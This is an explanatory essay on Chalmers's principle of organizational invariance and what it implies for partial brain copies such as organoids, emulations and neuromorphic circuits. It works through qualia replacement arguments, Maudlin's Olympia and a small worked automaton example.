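# Systems that duplicate only part of a brain's causal organization

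## What is organizational invariance?

Organizational invariance is the philosopher David Chalmers's principle that a system's conscious experience depends on how its parts affect one another, and that the material of the parts matters only so far as it shapes those effects. Suppose an engineer built a copy of a human brain with a silicon chip for every neuron, and the chips affected one another exactly as the neurons do. If the principle is true, the copy would see, hear and feel just what the original does.

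In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers uses "experience" in a narrow sense borrowed from Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs and a stab of pain are all experiences, and philosophers call their felt qualities qualia. Chalmers distinguishes experience from the abilities that normally accompany it, such as telling colours apart or reporting on one's own states. Even if a scientist fully explained how a brain sorts wavelengths of light and reports the result, it would still make sense to ask why the sorting comes with an experience of red. The principle of organizational invariance does not answer that question. It is a proposed lawlike link between organization and experience, and it does not explain why the link exists, just as the law of gravity links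 mass to force without explaining why.

### Functional organization

The organization in question is an abstract pattern of cause and effect. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a functional organization by giving three things:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. rules of dependence, which give each component's next state from the present states of all the components and whatever inputs arrive, and which give the system's outputs from the component states.

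The definition doesn't specify what the components are. A physical system has a given organization if it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the parts influence one another as the rules require. The parts could be neurons, chips, or even people with radios who each do the work of one neuron.

Chalmers describes the pattern as one of interaction among components "and perhaps between these components and external inputs and outputs". The "perhaps" hardly matters for a duplicate of a whole brain in a working body, which would have the inputs and outputs too. It matters more for a system that has lost its senses. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) considers a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, but who plainly still has a mind. He gives two ways to describe such a person. The first moves the boundary of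 the system inward, so that the inputs are stimulations of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, which seldom occur but would change the person's state if they did. The second leaves out inputs and relies on dependencies inside the brain, of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, that one would be too".

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground has the same pattern of interaction as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If a surgeon gradually replaced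 a digestive system with pieces of metal that kept the same causal pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Chalmers claims that experience is an organizational invariant, which gives the principle its name. He also uses this claim to answer the objection that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Wind and air are essential to a hurricane, but he thinks nothing of that sort is essential to a mind.

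### The principle and its two clauses

According to the principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain, and in corresponding states, has qualitatively identical experiences (ones that feel exactly alike). Chalmers calls a system that matches the original in organization and state a functional isomorph of it.

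The first clause limits the grain of the description, which is how finely it divides a system into components and states. At a very coarse grain, a brain is a two-component system, one component per hemisphere, and plenty of simple machines could match that. At the coarsest grain, every object has the organization of a machine with one state. Without a limit, the principle would therefore imply that rocks have human experience. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might also do. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reads the clause in the same way, as a level of detail at which two matching systems must have exactly the same behavioural capacities.

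This clause requires the systems' internal workings to match, and behaviour only determines how detailed that match has to be. Philosophers often discuss a giant lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores a ready answer for every possible series of inputs. It could behave just like a person, but it would have nothing like a person's network of interacting parts, so it would not be anyone's functional isomorph and the principle would not apply to it.

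The principle's second clause requires each component of one system to be in the state that corresponds to its counterpart's state at the time in question. This is needed because two systems can have the same parts and the same rules while their parts are doing different things. Chalmers's example is his sleeping twin, who might count as sharing his organization but certainly does not share his experiences.

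### Combinatorial state automata

Chalmers makes the idea of organization formal with the combinatorial state automaton, an abstract machine whose total state is a list of component states. Its definition has three parts:

- a state vector, S = (S₁, …, Sₙ), with one entry for each component, each entry taking one of a finite number of values;
- an input vector, I = (I₁, …, Iₖ);
- transition rules, S′ⱼ = fⱼ(S, I), one for each component, which give its next value from the old state and input, with similar rules for any outputs.

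A physical system implements the automaton if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system, and if the system's state and input together reliably cause it to enter the state the rules require. This must hold for every combination of states and inputs in the definition, including those that never occur.

A simple example shows why that last requirement matters. Suppose two lamps follow a rule that, at each tick of a clock, each lamp takes the state the other just had. If both start on, both stay on. Two lamps with their switches glued on would have the same history. But if someone turned off one lamp in each pair, the first pair would start swapping states and the glued pair would not, so the glued pair does not implement the rule. Chalmers makes the same point with a videotape of his life, which goes through the right sequence of states but cannot go through any other.

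Chalmers was answering the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simpler kind of machine whose states have no internal parts. Putnam relabelled the states that the rock happens to pass through to match the machine's sequence. Chalmers replies that relabelling reproduces a single run at best. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each state sets a condition on what must happen next, and almost no physical object satisfies all of these conditions. Chalmers concedes that his account still allows some false implementations, which record their entire past in every component. With three components, such a system would triple in size at each step and soon outgrow the known universe, so the flaw has no practical effect.

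A more awkward worry, which Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin, concerns the states never entered. Suppose somebody blocks a connection in a part of the brain that is idle at the moment. Some of the rules for unentered states now fail, although nothing that is actually happening has changed. The organization has changed, but it is hard to believe that the person's experience would change. In the 1996 paper, Chalmers says the problem needs separate treatment, which he does not give there.

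Other philosophers want the relevant organization specified more strictly. The original principle lets investigators postulate a level of description. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) would instead require them to identify the organization from the system's own dynamics and test it by intervening on the system. A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), calls the result an "intrinsic version of organizational invariance". Both papers keep the central idea that organization is what matters.

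### The two replacement arguments

Many people find the principle incredible. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could be trained to take on the organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. John Searle raised a similar objection about water pipes. Chalmers answers that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons looks no more likely to produce experience, even though it does. Since intuitions alone don't settle the question, he offers two thought experiments. In each, he assumes that the principle is false and derives a result that he thinks nobody should accept.

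In the Fading Qualia argument, Chalmers supposes that a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, has no experience at all. In principle, he could be turned into Robot in small steps by replacing neurons with chips that do the same local job. In his example, he is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms. Experience is present at the start of the series and absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually. If it vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could eliminate a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law has a discontinuity of that kind. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series, Joe, would see perhaps a tepid pink and hear the crowd as a distant rumble. Joe has the same organization as Chalmers, so he still praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, and on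 a functional account of judgment he believes what he says. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the alternative, that nothing fades and Robot is conscious.

That argument could show only that isomorphs have some experience, which might still differ in kind from ours, with blue in place of red. The Dancing Qualia argument is meant to rule this out. If a silicon isomorph sees blue where Chalmers sees red, there is a series of systems between them, with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so some neighbouring pair must differ noticeably, although no more than a tenth of the brain separates them. The silicon version of that tenth could be installed in the first system's head as a backup circuit, with a switch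 that connects either it or the neural circuit to everything else. By hypothesis, each flip of the switch changes the colour the person sees. But the processing carries on just as it would have without the flip, so the person cannot form the thought that something odd has happened. If the isomorph did see blue, then, an alert, rational person's colour experience could change back and forth without their ever noticing.

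Both arguments hold the organization fixed. Every system in the series has all the components, connections and inputs of the original, and only the material of some components differs, so no step in either argument removes part of the brain.

Chalmers offers the two as plausibility arguments and says they fall short of proof. Critics have challenged the premise about Joe. Chalmers accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experiences, as when patients deny that they are blind, but he attributes such cases to damaged reasoning, and Joe's reasoning is intact. Mogensen reports Block's reply that Joe's introspection is failing completely and that this is a pathology. On Block's view, calling Joe healthy because his organization is normal assumes the point at issue. Mogensen thinks the premise needs firmer support and would not be surprised if somebody found it, since something about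 Joe's case is plainly bizarre. His own reply to the argument is based on the vagueness of the boundary of consciousness and does not dispute that premise.

Dancing Qualia has a different weak point. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that it confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Before the flip, the connected system consists of the body, most of the brain and the neural circuit. After it, a second system is connected, with the silicon circuit in place of the neural one. The second system's experience differs from the first's, but it does not follow that either system experiences the difference. Chalmers anticipated a version of this problem and limits the swap to a tenth of the brain, or perhaps a quarter at most. If the switch exchanged half a brain, he thinks, one could reasonably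 say that each flip creates a new person, who would have no change to notice. The objection is less persuasive for smaller circuits, and Chalmers suggests that colour experience may depend on only a small area of visual cortex. Still, the argument needs a reason to count one subject where the critics count two, and he does not give one. He once thought Dancing Qualia was the stronger of the two arguments, but Mogensen notes that he has since reversed that ranking.

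### A sufficient condition

If the arguments succeed, they show that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. In Chalmers's terms, organization suffices for experience "with natural necessity", meaning that it does so under the actual laws of nature, even if one can coherently imagine a world where it does not. Neither argument supports the converse, that systems with the same experiences must have the same organization. A mouse's functional organization differs from any human's, so the principle does not imply that the mouse has experiences or that it lacks them.

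The principle also does not guarantee that a silicon isomorph of a brain is possible. Chalmers claims only that if there is one, it has the same experiences. Mogensen observes that the principle is consistent with the view that nothing without neurons, glia and the like could match a conscious brain's organization, and he cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with that view. The principle also does not identify which features of a brain's organization give rise to experience, a question Chalmers leaves to future theory.

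Searle suggested that a person whose neurons were replaced with silicon might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers answers in a footnote that this case is irrelevant, because when a system does not duplicate the original organization, "the principle does not even come into play".

Scientists now build three kinds of system that duplicate only part of a brain's causal organization. Brain organoids are small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, with some of a brain's cell types but without its full layout. Partial brain emulations are computer models that reproduce the neurons and connections of only part of a brain. Neuromorphic models of cortical circuits are networks of model neurons, patterned on a patch of cortex, that run on electronic hardware designed to imitate nerve cells. None is a functional isomorph of a whole brain, but it is a separate question whether a faithful copy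 of one part could satisfy the principle for that part alone.

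## What does the principle say about a copy of only part of a brain?

The principle of organizational invariance applies to two systems only if their causal organization matches completely at a fine enough grain. A copy of part of a brain does not match the whole brain, so the principle gives no reason to think the copy has the whole brain's experiences. But the copy might match the part, and then the principle could apply to those two. Whether the copy matches the part depends on exactly what it leaves out.

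### A system with three components

An artificial example, small enough to follow by hand, makes the differences easier to see. Take a system with three components, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every tick of a clock, all three change at once by these rules, where a prime marks the next value:

- A′ = B
- B′ = A XOR C
- C′ = A

At each step, A takes the value B just had, C takes the value A just had, and B takes the XOR ("exclusive or") of the values A and C just had, which is 1 if they differed and 0 if they were the same. If we write the state as three digits in the order A, B, C, a system that starts at 100 goes through 011, 110, 111, 101, 001 and 010, and then returns to 100. The remaining state, 000, leads only to itself. In Chalmers's terms, this is a combinatorial state automaton with no inputs. It has eight transitions, and the run from 100 uses seven of them.

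Nobody would think this system is conscious. It represents a whole brain, and A and B represent the copied part.

### Six ways to be partial

The simplest kind of partial copy lacks some of the brain's components, but it isn't always obvious what the components are. When Chalmers imagines replacing a brain with chips, he sets aside the question of glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), but adds that if they play a non-trivial role, they belong to the organization and need replacing too. So a model with every neuron and no glia could be complete or partial, depending on what glia do.

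A copy can also have all the components but match their connections only statistically. An engineer who doesn't know which neuron contacts which may still know how often neurons of one type contact neurons of another, and can draw connections at random with those frequencies. The rules of dependence specify which component affects which, so a random draw will almost always produce a different organization. Even one wrong connection can change how the system behaves. Suppose A takes its next value from C instead of B, and nothing else changes. The system still has four connections, one into A, two into B and one into C. But from 100 it now goes to 011, then alternates between 110 and 011 forever.

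Some copies leave out state variables. A model with fixed synaptic strengths, for example, lacks the variable that tracks how a real synapse changes strength with use. Whether such an omission makes a copy partial depends on the grain. The principle requires a match only at a grain fine enough to determine behavioural dispositions, so a variable that doesn't affect them can be left out. This test is awkward to apply to a part of a brain, such as a patch of cortex, because it has no behaviour of its own. The natural substitute for behaviour is the signals that the part sends out, so a description is fine enough if it determines how every possible pattern of input would affect those signals. Chalmers doesn't say how to choose the grain for a part, so his definition doesn't settle whether this one is right.

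Counterfactual transitions are the ones a system would make from states it never enters. A copy can go through all the right states and still lack some of these transitions. Chalmers's videotape of his life is an extreme case, since it lacks all of them. In a milder case, a circuit has one broken connection that would have carried no signal during the run anyway.

Another problem is what to supply in place of the boundary signals, which pass between the part and the rest of the brain. A copy of the part might receive nothing, a constant value, a recording, random noise (which many circuit models use), or live signals from a body or a brain. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes surgeons who move a brain to a vat and keep it connected to its body by attaching a wireless device to each cut end of every severed nerve. Each signal still depends on the state of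 the body as it did before, so the brain's organization survives. A recording could reproduce the values of the signals, but those values would no longer depend on anything the brain or the body did.

Finally, a copy might run for only a short time. Chalmers's definitions set no minimum duration, so a copy that was complete in every other way and lasted one second would be an isomorph for that second. Clock time may not even be the right measure. Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that a machine performing one step every thousand years would still carry out the same computation. He finds it odd that such a machine could have an experience lasting billions of years, but he sees no way to turn this into an objection.

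A short run matters mainly because it can hide other defects. If an engineer copies A and B and supplies a constant 0 in place of C, the copy agrees with the original after one tick and disagrees after two. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* that, over a finite stretch of time, every open physical system implements the trace of a given automaton running a given program on a given input. A trace is the sequence of states on that one run. He concludes that functional accounts can never explain feelings. Chalmers would reply that matching a trace is not implementing the automaton, however long the trace is. But Bishop's claim does show that a match of states proves little if nobody has tested how the copy responds in other conditions.

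### Replaying the missing signals

Suppose the engineer copies A and B exactly, keeping the rules A′ = B and B′ = A XOR C, but doesn't build C. The rule for B still needs a value for C, so the engineer supplies one through an input line. If the value is always 0, the copy alternates between 10 and 01. If it is always 1, the copy cycles through 10, 00, 01 and 11. In the original, A and B go through 10, 01, 11, 11, 10, 00 and 01.

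The engineer can do better by recording the values that C took during the original run, which were 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and playing them into the copy. The copy then matches the original's A and B at every tick. To test the match, the engineer flips A from 1 to 0 at the start in both systems. The original now starts at 000 and stays there. The copy starts at 00 and stays there for one tick, but then the recording supplies a 1 that C would not have produced, and the copy moves to 01.

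| Tick | Original (A, B, C) | Copy with C held at 0 (A, B) | Copy with C replayed (A, B) | Original after the flip (A, B, C) | Replayed copy after the flip (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 000 | 00 |
| 1 | 011 | 01 | 01 | 000 | 00 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 000 | 01 |
| 3 | 111 | 01 | 11 | 000 | 10 |
| 4 | 101 | 10 | 10 | 000 | 00 |
| 5 | 001 | 01 | 00 | 000 | 01 |
| 6 | 010 | 10 | 01 | 000 | 11 |

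In all of these runs, the copy obeys the same local rules as the original. Its dynamics can still differ because they depend on input from outside the part. Its counterfactuals differ because, in the original, that input depends in turn on the part. A affects C at the next tick, and C affects B at the tick after that. The recording breaks this loop, so the copy responds correctly to a disturbance only until the effects would have left the part and come back. Similarly, a region of cortex with recorded inputs would respond correctly only for as long as signals take to reach other regions and return.

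The replayed copy has the same organization as A and B considered as an automaton that takes C as an input. It doesn't have the same organization as the whole system, because nothing in it obeys the rule C′ = A. The automaton has four states and two possible inputs, which gives eight transitions, and the copy would make all eight correctly. So would the copy with C held at 0, provided its input line could carry a 1. If the engineer had soldered the line to 0, the rule for B would be B′ = A, and half of the eight transitions would be missing.

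The description of a part like this has to include its inputs. Chalmers allowed that one might describe the brain of a blind, deaf and paralysed person without inputs, using only the dependencies inside it. That doesn't work for A and B, because in the original run the state 01 leads to 11 on one occasion and to 10 on another, so no rule that mentions only A and B can be right. The same is true of a brain region that constantly receives signals from other regions.

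Replay can also replace every connection in a system. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists cut all the connections between a brain's neurons and give each neuron an "impulse cartridge", which stimulates it just when its neighbours would have. They then scatter the neurons across the universe. If the engineer did this to A, B and C, each component would receive a recording of its old inputs, and the run would look the same as before. But if the engineer flipped A at the start, all three components would be back on the original sequence at the next tick, because nothing now depends on A. Each component still obeys its own rule. Small enough parts are therefore easy to duplicate exactly, but a collection of such duplicates may preserve nothing of how the parts affected one another. Maudlin makes the same point against Zuboff, whose scattered neurons no longer run the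 brain's program.

### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin's argument uses replay to attack the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness. He asks how little a machine can physically do while still running a program. Suppose a program produces a toothache when run on a certain input, and an ordinary machine called Klara runs it on that input. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right on this run, and uses pipes to connect duplicates of any trough that Klara visits twice.

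Maudlin then describes a second machine, Olympia. Its main part is an arm that travels along the row, filling or emptying each trough just as Klara would have done. The arm alone is a kind of recording, since it makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. To let Olympia respond to other contents, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If a trough has the wrong contents, its float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia therefore responds correctly to every input, so it runs the program. On the original input, though, no float moves, and all the copies of Klara stay still.

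According to Maudlin, somebody who thinks that consciousness is a matter of computation is committed to three claims that can't all be true:

- Running the right program on the right input is sufficient for the experience.
- A system has the experience only if it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- Experience at a given time depends only on physical activity at that time, so an inert object that doesn't interact with the system makes no difference.

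If the first claim is true, Olympia has a toothache. The copies of Klara do nothing during the run, so the third claim implies that the arm would have the toothache without them. That contradicts the second claim, because the arm alone computes nothing of interest.

Maudlin argues that a computationalist can't give up the first claim, and that giving up the second would remove the core of the view, so only the third is left to contest. He uses examples to show the consequences of contesting it. If somebody hung a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each idle Klara, touching nothing, the copies would jam if they were ever released. Olympia would then no longer run the program, and the toothache should vanish. If the chains slowly rusted until, between one run and the next, they became too weak to pull out a block, the toothache should stop at that point, although nothing that happens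 during the run would be different. Maudlin concludes that the computationalist must give up the third claim entirely, and that even this would not explain how an untouched piece of metal could matter. He applies the same reasoning to a brain with a severed idle connection. If recordings of every neuron's firing matched exactly on two occasions, and somebody had cut an idle synapse in between, the computationalist would have to accept that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second.

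Organizational invariance corresponds to the first of the three claims and is only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't have this last consequence. Cutting the idle synapse changes the brain's organization, so the principle implies nothing about the brain's experience afterward, including whether it has changed. Only someone who also thinks consciousness requires the old organization has to accept the odd result.

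The principle and the third claim together imply that if Olympia shares the organization of a conscious system, then both Olympia and the bare arm, which merely replays a sequence, are conscious. Chalmers would presumably not accept this, because he denies that a videotape of his life would be a cognitive system. He could avoid it by rejecting the third claim. He might also deny that Olympia has the right organization, because Maudlin identifies each state of the machine with a single position of the arm, whereas Chalmers requires every component of the state to have its own region.

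Others dispute Maudlin's argument. *Conscious Computations* replies that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) discusses a computer whose backup machinery is disconnected, so that it "derails" when it gets the wrong input. It no longer runs the full program, but its working parts still affect one another, so it implements a more limited computation that may be sufficient for consciousness. A system that replays a movie, without checking at each step whether it has gone off course, implements no interesting computation and can't be conscious. This compromise is attractive because it explains why losing an idle backup seems much less serious than replacing the whole process with a recording. But it requires only some of the transitions, whereas Chalmers requires all of them, and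 someone would have to specify which ones are needed.

Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system would have done under other conditions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious machines, follows the philosopher Colin Klein in stating the problem: computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* agrees with Chalmers that an implementation must hold across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined, and dismisses matching a single recorded run as a trick.

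For a partial copy, it matters whether the missing parts were active or idle. If a copy lacks only connections that carry no signal during a run, Maudlin's third claim implies that their absence makes no difference to that run, while Chalmers's definition puts the copy outside the principle. But replaying C removes a connection that was in use, because A changed C and C changed B in the original run. Maudlin thinks a theory of consciousness must consider active causal connections as well as counterfactual ones, so he and Chalmers would both deny that the replayed copy of A and B is equivalent to the whole, even though the two go through the same states.

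### From a part to its copy

If we apply the principle to a whole conscious brain, nothing follows about a device that copies only one part of it, because the device isn't an isomorph of the whole brain.

Chalmers's remark about Searle's paralysis case, that the principle "does not even come into play", also applies to a copy of only part of a brain. Even if the copy is perfect, the principle doesn't imply that it has any share of the brain's experience, whether it covers a tenth of the brain or nine tenths.

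The principle implies that if P is a conscious system in its own right, and D is an isomorph of P in corresponding states, then D has the same experiences as P. Suppose that a small area of visual cortex determines which colours a person sees, as Chalmers thinks possible. It doesn't follow that the area itself sees anything. D would have whatever experiences P has as a separate system, and they might be nothing like the person's.

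Chalmers's framework allows a part to be a system of this kind. He holds that one physical object can implement many computations at once, including sub-computations of the main one. He also suggests that a powerful computer running two complex AI programs could have two minds, so a mind would belong to a pairing of an object with an automaton, not to the object alone. Whether any part of a working brain is conscious is disputed. Mogensen, for instance, explores the view that the parts of a conscious pattern of brain activity are conscious only because they belong to that pattern.

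If D is an isomorph of P, then P is also an isomorph of D, so if D were conscious, P would have the same experiences. Therefore, if P isn't conscious, neither is any isomorph of P. The principle can rule out experience in some partial copies, but only if we already know that the copied part has none.

D also has to be in the same state as P, and substituted signals can prevent this. With C held at 0, the copy in the example has the same rules as the original A and B, and it is in the same state at ticks 0, 1 and 4. Taken literally, the principle makes the copy a momentary isomorph of the part at those ticks. But a toothache lasts longer than a moment, and for an experience that takes several ticks, the match would have to last as long as the experience. At ticks 2 and 3 the copy's state differs from the part's, so we can't infer the copy's experience at those ticks from the part's.

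Often D will not even be an isomorph of P, because its connections match P's only statistically or its components lack some of the states that P's components have. Then the principle implies nothing about D, whichever system we compare it with. To conclude that D has no experience, one would need a further claim about which kinds of organization are necessary for consciousness, and neither of Chalmers's replacement arguments supplies one.

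Some functionalists hold a stronger principle that also covers imperfect copies. Pelczar defines mainstream functionalism as the view that systems with identical global functional organization have identical mental properties, and systems with similar organization have correspondingly similar ones. Applying the second half to an imperfect copy of a brain would require a way to measure similarity. In the three-component system, changing one of the four connections turned a cycle of seven states into an alternation between two. Brains are far more tolerant, since people lose neurons without such drastic changes, but a measure of similarity would have to distinguish the losses that matter. It would also have to handle copies of parts, since an exact copy of one neuron matches part of a brain perfectly but is not at all similar to a whole brain.

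The Fading Qualia argument gives no reason to think that experience would survive, or that it would disappear, if we removed neurons one at a time instead of replacing them. The argument depends on Joe still functioning normally while his experience fades. Chalmers accepts that experience fades in ordinary cases where functioning changes too. A person who is falling asleep doesn't believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog's poorer experience of colour goes with a poorer ability to tell colours apart. If somebody's brain lost its neurons one by one, their abilities would change along with their experience, and they need not be systematically wrong about anything.

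### The disconnected backup circuit

The Dancing Qualia argument includes a partial duplicate, a silicon backup of up to a tenth of Chalmers's brain. In the main version, the backup and the neural circuit it copies both stay connected to their transducers, which bring signals in, so that each one's state evolves as it should. Only one at a time is connected to its effectors, which send signals out to the rest of the brain, so the neural circuit is left "dangling" after the switch flips. Chalmers also mentions a version in which both the backup's transducers and its effectors are disconnected. He thinks this would change a few details but not the moral.

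He calls the dangling circuit irrelevant to functional organization because it doesn't affect any other component or direct behaviour. He says that before the flip he "might as well have eaten" the backup, and that after it somebody could destroy the neural circuit without making any difference. This is reasonable for his purposes, because he is asking what the person experiences, and a circuit that influences nothing else isn't part of the person's organization. He doesn't ask whether the circuit has any experience of its own.

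While its transducers are attached, the backup has the same rules as the neural circuit, receives the same inputs, goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although its outputs don't go anywhere. It is therefore an isomorph of the neural circuit, if we consider that circuit as a system by itself. His principle then implies that either both circuits have experiences of their own, and the same ones, or neither does.

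The three-component system shows how the backup differs from a replayed copy. Suppose the engineer builds a second A and B and feeds them the live value of the original C. The two pairs match at every tick. If the engineer flips the original A to 0 at the start, C stays at 0 and the second pair alternates between 10 and 01. The second pair therefore responds to changes in the original, whereas a recording of C would not. But if the engineer flips the second A instead, C is unaffected, because signals pass only from the original to the second pair, and the second pair goes through the same sequence as the flipped copy in the table.

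When nothing is attached to the backup, it keeps its rules but receives none of the signals that drive the neural circuit, so the two soon end up in different states. Somebody would have to reset the backup before the switch could put it smoothly in control, which is presumably one of the details Chalmers has in mind. Once the two states differ, the backup would no longer be an isomorph of the neural circuit in its current state, even if the neural circuit were conscious.

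Chalmers's claim that an idle circuit makes no difference to the person relies on something close to Maudlin's claim that an inert object with no influence on a system can't alter its experience. Maudlin uses this claim to argue against computational theories of consciousness, while Chalmers uses it to defend one. But the two cases aren't quite parallel. A float would release a copy of Klara if Olympia's data were different, so the copies support some of Olympia's counterfactual responses. Chalmers's switch flips only if someone outside the system flips it, so the backup circuit supports none of the person's counterfactual responses.

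Chalmers says that scientists could in principle carry out his experiment, and he predicts that he would report a constant shade of red. The whole person would make that report, using whichever circuit was attached at the time. The detached circuit has no route to the person's mouth or hands, so the report would be the same whether or not that circuit had an experience.

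## Would a part of a brain running alone have part of an experience?

Organizational invariance leaves open whether a detached circuit, like the backup in the Dancing Qualia argument, has any experience of its own. Some theories of consciousness imply an answer, and a few imply that a small piece of a brain could have a small piece of an experience. But "a piece of an experience" can mean several things, and a circuit might have one in some senses but not others.

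### Four senses of fragmentary experience

The phrase could refer to:

- an experience with fewer contents, such as the sight of a red patch with no sounds, bodily feelings or thoughts alongside it;
- a lower degree of consciousness, so that the system is conscious, but less so than a person who is wide awake;
- a borderline case, in which there is no fact of the matter about whether the system has any experience, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald;
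- an experience that belongs to no subject, so that there is a sensation of red but nobody who has it.

Experiences can have fewer contents than usual. The clinical paper *Visual Perception and Awareness* describes achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision that follows damage to the cortex. Someone with achromatopsia isn't conscious of colour but is still aware of the shape and motion of objects. But this person still has nearly all of a working brain, whereas an isolated colour area would have at most one kind of content and no other part of the brain.

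Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees. *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), by Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, argues that it doesn't. People who are drowsy, lightly anaesthetized or severely brain-damaged differ from alert people in several ways, including how much they perceive and how well they can use it to reason or act. Someone can be better off in one respect and worse off in another, so no single scale runs from less conscious to more. The paper also denies that having a point of view is a matter of degree. Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2022) argues that the usual objections to degrees of consciousness fail, that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, and that most theories imply that it does.

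This dispute affects how to describe a small circuit that has only colour sensations. On the view of Bayne and his colleagues, it is conscious of less than a person is, but it is not less conscious. Lee allows that it could be both. Nick Bostrom has proposed that there can be a fractional quantity of an experience whose quality is unchanged, which is more like having less than one copy of it.

Some vision scientists have taken seriously the idea of an experience without a subject, though it sounds paradoxical. *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* considers whether it might be an illusion that the same person perceives both colour and motion. On this suggestion, a person at a given moment is only "a temporary composition of different mental events", so a single event could presumably occur without a person.

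The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) proposes in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* that experiences may sometimes belong to no definite number of subjects. He builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that a mental process is conscious if it is "famous" in the brain, meaning that it influences many other processes. In Schwitzgebel's model, a million people stand for the processes, and a person's fame is the number of others who represent that person's state, from 0 to 999,999. He then imagines two million numbered people, each of whom can represent only those whose numbers are within a million of their own. Two separate groups of a million would make two subjects, and a fully connected group would make one. In this case the groups overlap, and counting each of them as a subject would give about two million. Schwitzgebel thinks it is better to say that there is no definite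 number of subjects. He admits that the case is far-fetched, though a piece of cortex whose connections thin out gradually toward its edges would have a similar structure.

### Building blocks and unified fields

Whether part of a brain running alone could keep any contents of experience depends on how a person's total experience relates to its parts. In 2000, John Searle distinguished two models. On the building-block model, the total experience consists of smaller experiences, such as the sight of red and the taste of coffee, each conscious in its own right. On the unified-field model, a person first has a conscious field, and each new sight or sound modifies it. Searle illustrates the second model with a person who wakes in a dark, quiet room. The person has almost nothing to perceive but is already conscious, and turning on the light changes that consciousness.

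The two models imply different results for a possible experiment. Suppose researchers triggered whatever neural activity normally goes with seeing red in a patient who was completely unconscious but whose brain was otherwise healthy. If the building-block model is correct, the patient should experience red and nothing else. Searle doubts this because he thinks only a brain that is already conscious can see red, but he calls his view an empirical hypothesis that research may refute. Running a copy of a colour area by itself would be a more extreme version of the experiment, since the rest of the brain would be missing rather than just unconscious.

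Bayne draws a similar line in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010). Atomists think that a person's total experience is made of states that are conscious independently of one another. Holists think that its components are conscious only as parts of the whole. Functionalism is compatible with both views. Fred Dretske, for instance, identifies conscious states with representations that supply information for controlling behaviour. A visual state and an emotional state could each do that separately, so Bayne classes the theory as atomist. On the global workspace theory, a signal becomes conscious when it wins a competition and the brain broadcasts it widely. The theory's advocates usually add that only one representation can win at a time, which makes it holist. An isolated visual area would have no other regions to broadcast to, so on this theory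 it would presumably have no experience.

Bayne's main argument for holism is based on the unity of consciousness, the claim that whatever someone experiences at one time is included in a single overall experience. If the parts were independently conscious, something further would have to explain why they always occur together, but no further explanation is needed if they are conscious only because they belong to the whole. The argument depends on unity having no exceptions, and patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected are the most obvious possible exceptions.

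Mogensen points out that Chalmers also accepts holism, with some caveats. So even someone who believes in organizational invariance may deny that a detached part of a brain keeps its share of the experience. But holism is compatible with the part having some experience. In Mogensen's formulation, a pain can persist while the rest of a person's experience changes, as long as it always belongs to some whole. He compares the pain to a sound wave, which can pass from air into water but can't exist without a medium. A detached part could then be conscious if its own activity amounted to a whole. Mogensen's "neural holism" makes this difficult for a small area, because it requires a pattern that integrates information across widely distributed groups of neurons.

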